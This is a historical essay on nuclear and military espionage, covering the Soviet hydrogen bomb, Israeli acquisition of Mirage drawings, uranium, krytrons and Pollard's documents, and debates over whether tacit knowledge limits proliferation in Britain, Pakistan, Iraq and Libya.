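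German Goncharov, a physicist who helped develop the 1955 Soviet bomb, has written the most detailed history of the Soviet work. His *American and Soviet H-bomb development programmes* (1996) traces the main physical ideas in both countries. A shorter version in Physics Today, *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996), concludes that espionage helped early Soviet theory but that Soviet physicists developed many important ideas independently. Goncharov had an interest in his laboratory's reputation, but he includes evidence of what Fuchs supplied, which a purely patriotic history might have left out.

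#### Hints from Fuchs

The case for crediting Fuchs is stronger than Bethe thought. Soviet intelligence had an account of radiation implosion from March 1948, almost six years before the January 1954 memo. Someone who had read it might have remembered the idea when the Sloika ran into trouble. No known document shows this happening, but the Soviet physicists could not agree on who first thought of the two-stage design, so nobody could prove that the intelligence report had played no part. One of the physicists, Lev Feoktistov, recalled rumors crediting Zeldovich, Sakharov, both men or someone else.

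In June 1948 the Soviet government responded to Fuchs's report by ordering more work on the hydrogen bomb and bringing in a group of theorists under Igor Tamm. The group included Sakharov, whose idea for the Sloika came out of its work. According to Wellerstein and Geist, the report's technical content was of limited value and contributed to neither the Sloika nor the two-stage bomb. The report may therefore have helped most by persuading officials that the Americans were serious, which led them to recruit people who then pursued a different design.

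#### Fallout

Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews proposed another explanation in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1990. They argued that Fuchs could not have given away a design that did not yet exist, and suggested that Soviet scientists had worked out the principle from the fallout of the Mike test. This is technically plausible, since Bethe's panel learned a lot about the Sloika from its fallout. A Russian physics journal printed a translation, and three veterans of the Soviet program, Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov, replied in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (1996), where they maintained that the design was Soviet.

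Soviet scientists tried to analyze the fallout from the Mike test. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected fresh snow after the test, but that a chemist poured the concentrated sample down the drain by mistake. Other Soviet samples may have survived, but nobody has produced a document showing that they revealed the two-stage principle.

#### An undiscovered spy

Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, veterans of the American weapons laboratories, claimed in *The Nuclear Express* (2009) that a spy at Los Alamos had given Moscow the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Historians told reporters that the case was sketchy but worth investigating, according to History News Network.

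The best evidence against both the spy and fallout theories is that Soviet scientists were still unsure, after developing their own two-stage bomb, whether American bombs worked the same way. Wellerstein and Geist cite a letter to the Communist Party leadership from Avraami Zavenyagin, a senior official in the atomic program, and others. Kurchatov had hidden the foreign origin of intelligence from most of his staff, so ordinary designers might not have known that a design was stolen, but it is much harder to believe that Zavenyagin would not have known.

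Wellerstein and Geist also argue that if Soviet intelligence had stolen the secret, its successors would have revealed the theft by now to discredit Sakharov, who became a leading dissident. This argument is weaker, because Russian intelligence apparently invented a spy in the 1990s to protect Theodore Hall and might also keep quiet about a real one. Independent discovery is still by far the best-supported explanation, although many of the relevant files remain closed.

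### The document John Wheeler lost

In January 1953 the Princeton physicist John Wheeler, who ran a hydrogen bomb project there called Matterhorn B, lost a six-page paper on the bomb on an overnight train to Washington. This possible leak did not involve spies at Los Alamos. Wellerstein reconstructs the episode from the FBI's file.

The paper was an extract from a top secret history that William Borden, the chief of staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, was compiling to show that Oppenheimer and the Atomic Energy Commission had held back the hydrogen bomb. Compartmentalization was supposed to prevent anyone from collecting so much sensitive information in one place. Borden's staff wanted Wheeler to check the technical part. They classified the extract only as secret, which let them send it by registered mail instead of with an armed guard.

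According to Wheeler's later summary, a reader could learn from the document that the United States was on the way to a successful hydrogen bomb and that several types seemed practical. The reader could also learn that a form of lithium was useful as fuel, that compression helped, and that radiation could provide the compression. These facts would have let a rival skip years of work on the Super. The Soviets already had the lithium idea by 1949, but no Soviet record of the two-stage principle exists from before 1954.

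Wheeler read the paper in his sleeping berth on the night of 6 January and believed he then put it back inside two envelopes in his suitcase. In the morning he took the larger envelope into the toilet and briefly left it behind. Another man went in after him, so Wheeler climbed on a washstand to look at him through a grating, and recovered the envelope as soon as the man came out. When he checked it at his seat at 7:20, the inner envelope with the hydrogen bomb paper was gone, but another classified paper was still there.

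J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, told his agents to follow every lead. They questioned Wheeler, the sleeping-car porter and a colleague who was on the train, had the car taken apart, and asked the railroad's track inspectors to search the line. The agents never found the paper. They thought Wheeler had probably failed to put it back in the envelope after reading it, and that someone had thrown it out with the trash.

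The Soviet Union is not known to have gained anything from what looked like one of the worst losses of the period. Zeldovich and Sakharov wrote their memo almost exactly a year later, which could suggest a Soviet theft, but no copy has turned up in a foreign archive, and a thief would probably have taken both classified papers. Soviet uncertainty about American designs also counts against theft.

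The loss did great harm inside the United States. President Eisenhower was furious, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy dismissed Borden. The Atomic Energy Commission only reprimanded Wheeler, because it considered him too valuable to lose. Borden came to suspect that Oppenheimer had arranged the loss, and in November 1953 he wrote to Hoover that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Borden had no new evidence, but Oppenheimer's enemies used the letter to start the proceedings in which Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954.

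### Why the age of a secret matters

Fuchs's information about the plutonium bomb stayed useful because it described a finished design, which would still work after Los Alamos had found better methods. His information about the hydrogen bomb described research in progress, which includes mistakes that nobody has found yet. Those mistakes can mislead a thief because the leading program's scientists seem to accept them.

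Zeldovich's group began theoretical work on fusion in June 1946, and Soviet physicists studied a version of the Super, which they called the Tube, alongside the Sloika. Bethe was right that the Super was a dead end, but it is hard to know how much of the Soviet work on it Fuchs caused. The Americans had spent years on the same idea without anyone misleading them, and Soviet physicists might have tried it anyway. Backing the Sloika also limited the damage, because it gave the Soviets a usable weapon while they looked for something better.

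A source who kept reporting could have corrected the error. Someone at Los Alamos in 1950 could have told Moscow that the Super was failing, and after March 1951 a single sentence about radiation and compression might have been more useful than all of Fuchs's hydrogen bomb material. Before that month, no spy could have stolen the two-stage design because it did not exist. Historians have not confirmed any Soviet source inside the later hydrogen bomb work. Even if Fuchs had kept meeting Feklisov for another ten years, he might not have learned that the Americans had changed their approach.

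## Allies who spied on each other's nuclear and aircraft programs

Governments on good terms have also taken each other's weapons secrets. The Soviet Union was formally an American ally when its agents got into Los Alamos, but the two governments never trusted each other much. Israel was on far better terms with the United States, France and Switzerland. Companies in these countries traded and licensed technology, and officials visited each other's plants, so spies could often use these existing channels.

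These governments spied for different reasons. Israel took the drawings of a French jet engine so that it could build the engine. American intelligence officers watched the French and Israeli nuclear programs to learn whether those countries would soon have the bomb. They did not need to copy the designs, because the United States had better ones.

### The Mirage engine drawings

After the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, France refused to deliver 50 Mirage fighters that Israel had already bought. The Israeli air force depended on Mirages and now needed another source of engines and parts. Switzerland flew Mirages too, and a Swiss company, Sulzer, built their Atar engines under French license. Alfred Frauenknecht headed a technical department at Sulzer. He began passing plans to Israel in the fall of 1968, the Jewish news agency JTA reported in *Israelis Have No Comment on Report*.

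Swiss police arrested Frauenknecht in September 1969, and he confessed. JTA's *Swiss Oust Israeli Aide for Connection with Alleged Theft of Mirage Plans* describes 20 crates of blueprints, models and tooling instructions that he allegedly smuggled across the Rhine by barge to Israeli agents in West Germany. *Mirage Plans* (1971), in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, puts the total at about 200,000 documents weighing more than two tons. The tooling instructions were especially useful because drawings alone don't show how a factory makes a part.

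Frauenknecht, who was not Jewish, said he felt a moral duty to help Israel. His lawyer argued that the duty to assist a person in danger also applies to states. The judges found that he was not driven by greed but was still interested in becoming rich, according to JTA's *Frauenknecht Gets 4 1/2 Years at Hard Labor*. Israel had paid him 860,000 Swiss francs, about $200,000. The Press gives 85,000 francs, probably because someone dropped a digit. The prosecution had asked for seven years, and the legal maximum was twenty. Switzerland also expelled the Israeli military attaché.

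Israel then built the Nesher, a near copy of the Mirage model that France had withheld, with the same type of engine. It entered service in the early 1970s. The Kfir, unveiled in 1975, kept much of the Mirage's shape but had an American engine. The stolen drawings were therefore most relevant to the Nesher and to the Mirages Israel already had. Some aviation writers say French industry quietly supplied parts for the Nesher despite the embargo. If so, the drawings saved less time than their volume suggests.

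France could stop its own factories from shipping aircraft, but it had already licensed a Swiss company to make the engine, so it depended on Swiss security and on the loyalty of engineers who might disagree with French policy.

### The missing uranium at Apollo

Israel had an office for collecting technology, the Science Liaison Bureau, known by its Hebrew acronym LAKAM. Mattson writes in *The NUMEC Affair* that Shimon Peres, then the senior official in the defense ministry, set it up in 1957 to serve the nuclear project. According to Israeli intelligence officials, its original purpose was to gather scientific information in friendly Western countries.

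The most serious allegation about Israeli spying in the United States is that agents took highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb, from the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC). The company made reactor fuel in Apollo, Pennsylvania, using uranium leased from the Atomic Energy Commission. Its president, Zalman Shapiro, was a chemist who had worked on the reactor for the first nuclear submarine. After an inventory in 1965 showed a shortage, the commission calculated that 178 kilograms of uranium-235 had gone missing since the plant opened. Known processing losses explained about half, but not the other 93.8 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. If Israeli agents took this uranium, they obtained fissile material in a quantity that no wartime spy had been able to give the Soviet Union.

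Several pieces of evidence point toward theft. The CIA came to suspect that uranium from NUMEC had reached Israel, and in April 1968 its director, Richard Helms, asked the attorney general to have Shapiro investigated. Glenn Seaborg, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded in 1978 that government inspectors had told him that enriched uranium picked up in Israel had been traced to a plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, which supplied NUMEC. In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that one night in 1965 he had seen men loading what looked like uranium canisters onto a truck. He said the shipping order listed Israel as the destination.

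This evidence is inconclusive. The employee came forward fifteen years later, while he was in a dispute with the plant's new owner. Seaborg wrote in his note of his conversation with the inspectors that the United States had legally sold enriched uranium to Israel, which could explain the sample. Mattson replies that the legal shipments were 93 percent enriched and the sample was 97.7 percent, a grade made only at Portsmouth and used only for naval reactors. That would be strong evidence, but the CIA has not released the measurements, and Seaborg's note, as Mattson quotes it, gives no enrichment level.

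Charles Keller, who oversaw uranium accounting at Apollo for the commission, thought the plant had probably lost most of the material through sloppy work. He added that a thief would choose a plant like that. The records show another 76 kilograms missing after 1968, which fits his view that ordinary losses were large. Shapiro denied any diversion until his death in 2016, and prosecutors never charged him. Congress's auditors reviewed the case in 1978 but did not resolve it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*.

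Mattson considers the evidence for diversion strong but not incontrovertible. "Plausible" might be a safer word than "strong" while the CIA's measurements remain secret.

### The krytron exports

The krytron case is much better documented. A krytron is a small, very fast electronic switch that can fire a nuclear weapon's detonators at the same instant. It also has ordinary uses, including in photocopiers. In the early 1980s Richard Kelly Smyth, a California engineer, shipped about 800 krytrons to Heli Trading, an Israeli company, without the required export approval. The Los Angeles Times' *Engineer Sentenced in Nuclear Trigger Case* reports that the government had refused him a permit for such a sale in the 1970s, so he very likely knew he needed approval.

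Heli Trading belonged to Arnon Milchan, an arms trader who later produced the Hollywood film *Pretty Woman*. He denied any part in the krytron deal and said he had let the Israeli government trade through his company. In 2013 he told Israeli television that he had worked for LAKAM and had run dozens of companies that helped it obtain nuclear parts and plans (Duke 2013, *Hollywood producer Arnon Milchan*). Peres said that he himself had recruited Milchan (International Business Times, *Hollywood Producer Arnon Milchan*).

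Prosecutors charged Smyth with 30 counts in 1985. He fled to Spain just before his trial and lived there under his own name until 2001, when a bank's routine check turned up the warrant. According to UPI's *U.S. man admits nuke-linked sale to Israel* (2001), he pleaded guilty to exporting one shipment of 50 krytrons and to lying about its contents. Israel denied that it had bought the devices for nuclear weapons and returned those it still had.

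The krytrons came too late to help Israel build its first bomb, since the CIA had judged by 1974 that Israel already had nuclear weapons. At most, they helped it build more or better ones. Krytrons were commercial products, so Smyth did not have to steal them. The only protection against this sale was the requirement for an export license, which he did not obtain.

### Jonathan Pollard

Jonathan Pollard, an intelligence analyst for the US Navy, volunteered to spy for Israel in mid-1984. LAKAM soon took over the operation, and its head, Rafi Eitan, directed it. Joseph Yagur, the science counselor at the Israeli consulate in New York, handled Pollard from day to day and paid him $1,500 a month, later $2,500.

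The CIA's *The Jonathan Jay Pollard Espionage Case* (1987) describes how Pollard passed classified material to Israel. In January 1985 he carried five suitcases of classified papers out of his office and told the guard he was moving them to another building. The guard let him leave a door open to make the trips easier. After that he delivered material every other Friday to a Washington apartment, where Israeli staff copied it. He passed on more than 800 documents and about 1,500 intelligence messages before the FBI arrested him on 21 November 1985 outside the Israeli embassy, where he had tried to take refuge.

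The Navy had ample warning. In 1980 it suspended his top secret clearance after he lied about contacts in South Africa and gave classified information to a South African attaché without permission. It restored his access in 1982. When he moved to a new counterterrorism center in 1984, the personnel file sent there omitted the episode.

Israel used Pollard mostly to learn about other countries' weapons rather than to copy them. Yagur's first priority was Arab and Pakistani nuclear programs, followed by chemical weapons and the Soviet air defenses and aircraft that Israel expected to face in Arab hands. Pollard also supplied information on Tunisian and Libyan air defenses. Yagur told him that Israel had used his material to plan its October 1985 air raid on the headquarters of the Palestine Liberation Organization near Tunis. The CIA concluded that Israeli officers "never expressed interest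 in US military activities, plans, capabilities, or equipment".

That conclusion relied largely on Pollard's own account, and it doesn't hold for Yagur's other work. Yagur was also receiving documents from Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at an Army weapons center in New Jersey, and photographing them in Kadish's basement. American prosecutors said these papers covered nuclear weapons, a version of the F-15 fighter and the Patriot missile. A handler could easily ask one source about Arab armies and another about American weapons without either knowing what the other was asked for.

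*The Jonathan Pollard Spy Case* (Richelson, 2012) explains why American officials were alarmed even though Pollard had helped an ally. The United States traded intelligence with Israel, and the stolen documents gave Israel information that American officials might have offered in exchange for something else. Israeli security officers could study the documents to learn how the Americans spied on Israel. A Soviet agent inside the Israeli government might also have obtained them, as had happened with several other allies.

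### American intelligence on the French and Israeli bombs

The United States also spied on its allies. In July 1965 an American reconnaissance jet flew over Pierrelatte in southern France, where the French were building a plant to enrich uranium for weapons, and France protested. France had tested its first bomb in 1960, so the Americans were trying to judge how large its arsenal would become. In the 1970s American officials began secretly helping French weapon designers, partly by telling them when an idea would not work, the kind of hint for which Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb program, had depended on spies.

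American intelligence was slower to find the Israeli program, which France had helped to equip. Cohen and Burr (2015) report that the first solid information about the reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, came in the summer of 1960 from an American corporate official who talked to diplomats in Tel Aviv. Some officials in Washington believed from the start that Israel wanted a nuclear weapon. When the American ambassador asked an Israeli finance official about the site that year, the official called it a textile plant. The National Security Archive (2015) quotes him as saying much later that he had made up the answer on the spot.

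Other friendly services also gathered intelligence on Israel's nuclear program. The National Security Archive's *The Israel-Argentina Yellowcake Connection* documents how Canadian intelligence discovered that Israel had bought uranium concentrate from Argentina in 1963 and 1964. The Canadians told the British and the Americans, who hesitated before accepting the report. The State Department then tried to find out what the uranium was for, but Israel was evasive.

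Even good intelligence did not give Washington control over Israeli decisions. It could show that Israel was probably building a bomb, but American leaders still had to decide whether to risk a quarrel over it. They may sometimes have found it convenient to be less certain.

### Why allies are hard to guard against

Intelligence officers from an allied country can often ask permission to visit a facility. On 10 September 1968, four Israelis visited NUMEC with the approval of the Atomic Energy Commission's security staff. Their host described them as coming from the embassy, the defense ministry and a "Department of Electronics", but all four were intelligence officers. One was Eitan, who later directed Pollard. The company told the commission that the discussion covered small plutonium-powered electric generators and used only unclassified information. The visit shows how little the commission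 learned about official visitors before approving them. It is not evidence of the alleged theft, because it came more than three years after the uranium shortage appeared.

Checking for sympathy toward an ally does not help much either, because such sympathy is common and legal, and very few people who feel it become spies. The FBI's file on Shapiro contains a lot about his support for Israel and his contacts with Israeli officials, but investigators could not learn from his opinions where the uranium had gone. A background check on Frauenknecht would probably have found nothing to explain his decision. Pollard gave more reason for suspicion because he lied and misused secrets, which would have been grounds to keep him away from classified papers whatever country he admired.

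Officials also had little incentive to find a theft, though this does not mean that they hid a proven one. J. Edgar Hoover approved the 1968 inquiry into Shapiro but wrote that he doubted the "advisability of getting into this". The next year he told the CIA that the only effective answer was to end Shapiro's access to secrets. The Atomic Energy Commission decided not to act, and Hoover dropped the case. The CIA kept some of what it knew from the FBI to protect its sources, so those building a criminal case did not have all the evidence. In August 1977 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, told Carter that nobody could prove or disprove a diversion. He also wanted to keep attention away from the CIA's information, particularly while the secretary of state was traveling in the Middle East.

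The penalties varied widely and did not track the material's value for building weapons.

| Person | Material for Israel | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Alfred Frauenknecht | Mirage engine drawings and tooling instructions | Four and a half years at hard labor, 1971 |
| Richard Kelly Smyth | About 800 krytrons | 40 months, with immediate eligibility for parole, and a $20,000 fine, 2002 |
| Jonathan Pollard | More than 800 documents and about 1,500 messages | Life in prison, 1987; parole in 2015 |
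| Ben-Ami Kadish | US Army weapons documents | $50,000 fine, 2009 |

Prosecutors did not charge Kadish until 2008, and they told a skeptical judge that the FBI had needed until then to assemble the evidence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ben-Ami Kadish gets $50K fine*. Kadish had stayed friends with Yagur for decades.

Pollard's sentence was the exception. He got life in prison, even though he had pleaded guilty and prosecutors had agreed not to ask for it. The CIA thought the judge had mainly considered the gravity of the offense, but had probably also considered that Pollard broke the plea agreement by giving an unauthorized interview. The timing was also bad for him, because the FBI had exposed several other major spies in 1985. For years, Israeli prime ministers asked American presidents to release him. George Tenet threatened to resign as CIA director if the White House agreed.

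The affair hurt Israel less than it hurt Pollard. Eitan had assured him that the United States would take no drastic action if it caught him, which was badly wrong about Pollard but fairly accurate about relations between the two governments. The Israeli inquiry found no cabinet minister complicit, and Israel did not officially acknowledge Pollard as its agent until 1998. In 1987 Israel gave command of a major air base to Aviem Sella, the air force colonel who had recruited Pollard, although an American court had just indicted Sella. He resigned the command under American pressure but kept his rank.

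## Why stolen designs need skilled people and industry

Alfred Frauenknecht sent Israel the drawings and tooling instructions for the Mirage engine, and the Israelis who received them had serviced Mirages for years. A country without that experience could have received the same documents and failed to build anything from them. Some of the skill needed to build an engine or a bomb is never written down, and using the documents takes training and equipment.

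### Tacit knowledge and absorptive capacity

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who settled in Britain. He summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". The historian Michael Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), explains that Polanyi used the idea to oppose state planning of science, because if research depended on personal skill, only researchers could manage it.

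In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied tacit knowledge by following British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of carbon dioxide laser, which a Canadian defense laboratory had announced. None of them got one working from published papers alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, but such contact did not always suffice. Some builders had kept certain electrical leads short without realizing that the length mattered, so they could not have warned anyone.

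Dennis gives the earlier example of the cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on it, but when Merle Tuve, a leading experimental physicist, wanted one in Washington, he still hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure it would work.

The term "absorptive capacity" comes from business research. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced it in a 1990 article to describe a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that a company's own research produces inventions and also keeps its staff able to understand other people's. A firm that stops doing research in a fast-moving field may lose the ability to tell which outside ideas are important.

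Tacit knowledge is a feature of what is being transferred, while absorptive capacity is a feature of the recipient. A circuit diagram is entirely explicit but useless to someone who can't read it. According to Dennis, many American physicists of the 1930s had learned to read circuit diagrams and solder as amateur radio operators. They could have used a stolen diagram at once, but even they might have failed to reproduce a device if its inventors had left out a step without noticing.

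A spy service can sometimes get tacit knowledge by recruiting or hiring someone who has it, but it can do little about its country's weak absorptive capacity, because building that capacity takes schools, factories and years of practice.

How much tacit knowledge a technique requires also changes over time. Early users of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, depended on a technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine that does the work, and staff need only learn to run it.

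### Does every program have to reinvent the bomb?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made the best-known case that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge. They wanted to know whether the world could ever forget how to make the bomb. The paper appeared in the *American Journal of Sociology*, and MacKenzie (1996) reprinted it almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines*.

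They start from the general premise that written instructions and tacit skill spread and survive differently. People can copy instructions without meeting whoever wrote them, and the instructions last as long as the documents do. Tacit skill passes between people who work together and is lost if nobody practices it. Anyone who wants it back has to develop it again, which may be no easier than it was the first time.

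MacKenzie and Spinardi's next premise is that nuclear weapons take a great deal of this skill. In May 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. That fall, the first plan for Los Alamos provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the unexpected work was practical, such as molding plutonium, casting explosives without cracks or bubbles, and firing every detonator at the same moment. In 18 months the laboratory received more than 20,000 explosive castings for test implosions and rejected many others. Physics was clearly not enough, though they acknowledge that some of what was missing may have been ordinary textbook knowledge from metallurgy and engineering.

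They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s, designers relied on computer programs of up to a million lines, but still called a prediction "pretty good" if the actual explosion came within 25 percent of it. The programs left out important parts of the physics, so designers had to judge which results to trust. A well-trained physicist needed about five years to become useful as a designer and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee thought the whole country had about fifty good designers. Another had tried and failed to write a secret textbook on weapon design.

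Manufacturing also took judgment, because no written rule could settle which defects in a part mattered. Designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200 reports of nicked or scratched parts a month for each type of weapon.

If drawings and textbooks were enough, later programs should have been much faster than the first. MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled approximate dates for each country.

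| Country | Work began | First test | Years taken | Attempt to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No evidence of one |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No evidence of one |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Unknown |

The later programs all took longer than the Manhattan Project, including the two that set out to copy its plutonium bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that these programs partly reinvented the weapon. They argue that if every country stopped designing nuclear weapons for about two generations, the skill might disappear, and even a government that had kept all the drawings would have to develop that skill again.

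### Weak points in the argument

The dates are the weakest evidence, because each of these countries also had to make its own fissile material. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. The countries also differed in how much they spent and how urgently they wanted a weapon.

Livermore comes closer to a fair test. It opened in 1952 with access to the American stock of fissile material and the written records of Los Alamos. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed. One explosion was so weak that the tower holding the device remained standing. Dennis treats the failures as a sign that the new laboratory lacked tacit knowledge. But its designers had chosen not to copy Los Alamos and had tried an untested core material, so the failures may reflect the risk of new designs more than a lack of tacit knowledge. The first tests by other countries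 all seem to have worked, which MacKenzie and Spinardi admit counts against a strong version of their view.

The interviews also have problems. In the early 1990s many weapons designers were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress a kind of judgment that only testing could develop. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that staff who favored a ban also thought this judgment important. A harder objection to answer is that the designers had spent their careers on small, efficient warheads with little margin for error. A country's first bomb can be large and inefficient, and one source called the physics of simple weapons "quite forgiving".

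An American experiment in the 1960s raised doubts about whether a first design requires an apprenticeship. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, Livermore picked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. In less than three years, they produced an implosion design that the laboratory's experts considered credible. But they never had to build it, and when they wanted to run an experiment, they described it on paper and experienced staff told them what the result would have been. They therefore avoided most of the practical problems that had taken so much effort at Los Alamos.

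Better tools reduce the need for skill further. By the mid-1990s a government could easily buy a computer as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s. Engineers gain experience with uranium and plutonium at nuclear power stations, and they learn to shape explosions by working on anti-tank weapons. James Tuck, who first suggested explosive lenses at Los Alamos, had worked on armor-piercing charges. The step from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb also seems to need less tacit knowledge, since three of the four countries that followed the United States took less time over it than the Americans had, with China taking only three years.

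MacKenzie and Spinardi accept most of these points but think some tacit knowledge is still necessary. Dennis makes the more limited and more defensible claim that a program without the skill will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but that the lack of skill is unlikely to stop it.

### Britain, which had people from Los Alamos

Britain should have found it easy to copy the American bomb, because more than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked in various parts of Los Alamos. When the government began its own bomb project in 1947, members of the mission wrote a working manual from memory because they had left their records in the United States. Klaus Fuchs was especially helpful because his spying had given him an outstanding memory of the work at Los Alamos and, unlike his colleagues, he had taken papers away.

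The British team could list the parts of the Nagasaki bomb but did not know how to make all of them. Nobody in the group had learned to make crucibles that would not react with molten plutonium. The explosive lenses shrank unevenly in their molds, and workers had to fill the gaps with adhesive tape.

The team also gave up on an exact copy. It thought a bomber should not take off with a fully assembled bomb, but then worried that assembling it in flight might start a chain reaction. William Penney, who led the project, changed the design of the bomb's center in September 1950, and the team changed it again the next year. In 1944 British planners had expected an atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 people. By the start of 1952 the program employed more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of whom worked on the weapon.

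By MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates, Britain took five years to build an atomic bomb and the Soviet Union four, although Britain had people who had worked at Los Alamos and the Soviets had Fuchs's documents but no such people. If tacit knowledge had been the main obstacle, Britain should have been faster. Priority and money explain the difference better. Stalin could give his bomb project whatever it needed, whereas the British project had to argue with other parts of government for skilled staff and had less to spend on fissile material. Britain's first plutonium-producing reactor, at Windscale, started up only in October 1950.

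The designers needed nearly all of the two years between then and the test in October 1952. Trials did not convince them that the imperfect lenses would work until that summer. People from Los Alamos probably spared Britain some mistakes, but they could not have made plutonium arrive sooner.

### Pakistan and A. Q. Khan

Abdul Qadeer Khan stole centrifuge designs, but he had also worked with the technology. He was a Pakistani metallurgist trained in West Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium. From 1972 he worked in Amsterdam for a contractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company that enriched uranium in gas centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate its isotopes. Khan helped translate German documents about an advanced model, which gave him access to secrets that his job would not normally have required. In December 1975 he returned to Pakistan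 with centrifuge designs and a list of the companies that supplied the parts.

Pakistan's industry could not yet make many of those parts, so the list of suppliers may have been as useful as the designs. Khan had also seen centrifuges running and knew people in the business. He soon had his own laboratory, at Kahuta near Islamabad. It first enriched a small amount of uranium in April 1978, a little over two years after his return, and probably reached weapons grade in the early 1980s. Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons on 28 May 1998, more than 22 years after the theft.

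The date of Pakistan's nuclear tests greatly overstates the technical difficulty of building a bomb. Pakistani scientists had tested a bomb's explosives without a nuclear core in 1983, and Pakistan could probably have assembled a bomb by the second half of the 1980s, about ten years after Khan came home. It held its nuclear tests in 1998, only after India had tested earlier the same month.

American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a uranium implosion weapon, reportedly one China had tested in 1966. Dennis cites press reports that China also provided enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. According to an account quoted by MacKenzie and Spinardi, Pakistan still took several years to master implosion. An American official remarked that having instructions doesn't guarantee success on the first attempt.

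Dennis concludes that China's gift of a bomb design did little to speed up the Pakistani bomb. That is plausible, but the dates do not prove it, because Pakistan was still building up its enrichment plant during the same years. Khan's theft probably saved more time than the Chinese design because it helped Pakistan produce fissile material, usually the slowest part of building a first bomb. Pakistan's own engineers still had to get thousands of centrifuges running.

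Khan later became a supplier himself. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the spread of centrifuge technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

### Iraq and Libya, which bought what they could

Iraq had much more money than Pakistan and a fairly large technical workforce. Its nuclear weapons effort seems to have begun in the mid-1970s. Foreign companies sold it vacuum furnaces for casting uranium, a press that could make explosive lenses, and high-speed cameras for studying implosion. In the late 1980s, German engineers also helped it with centrifuges. MacKenzie and Spinardi regard Iraq as an experiment in whether modern equipment can replace tacit knowledge. Iraq still had no bomb by the Gulf War of 1991.

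Inspectors in Iraq after the war found at least five weapon designs. David Dorn, an American weapons designer, considered them all primitive, though each was better than the one before. The bomb had to be small, probably so it would fit on a missile, and the Iraqis doubted they could compress the core strongly enough. So they planned to use a core so close to starting a chain reaction that one inspector said he would not want to be around if it fell off a desk.

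Iraq's bigger problem was getting fissile material. In 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed the French-supplied reactor that might have produced its plutonium, so the Iraqis turned to enriching uranium, which was harder. One of their methods used calutrons, the electromagnetic separators used at Oak Ridge during World War II. According to Dennis, Western intelligence agencies missed the significance of this because they expected Iraq to start where other countries had left off rather than repeat the Manhattan Project.

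MacKenzie and Spinardi stress Iraq's shortage of skilled people. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer puts more weight on the state in *Unclear Physics* (2016), for which she interviewed scientists and officials. She argues that Saddam Hussein's government supervised its nuclear program badly, and that scientists could conceal how little progress they were making. She also thinks Iraq came close to succeeding. Since a war ended the program, its failure by 1991 is weak evidence that Iraq would never have built a bomb.

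Libya did not come close to building a nuclear weapon, despite buying both equipment and a design. Khan's network sold it centrifuges and parts from 1997, and a few years later supplied documents on a weapon design. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in December the Libyan leader, Muammar Qaddafi, gave up the program. By then Libya had set up only a few centrifuges and had not enriched any uranium. Libyan officials told international inspectors that nobody in the country had been competent to evaluate the weapon design.

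Libya could ask its suppliers for advice and training, so a lack of tacit knowledge does not fully explain this failure. Braut-Hegghammer argues that Qaddafi had so weakened the state's institutions that Libya could not run such a project. Dennis notes that Qaddafi had also spent heavily on advanced conventional weapons that his armed forces could not operate. The Libyan program had money, equipment and drawings but too few people able to use them, which makes it an extreme example of low absorptive capacity.

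### Can a modest state manage without stealing?

Scott Kemp, a former State Department science adviser, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that enriching uranium no longer takes rare skill. He examined the history of centrifuges in some twenty countries, along with once-secret British and American government studies, and concludes that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that technology had been a real barrier, but that this barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The machines had hardly changed, but ordinary engineering had advanced enough to build them.

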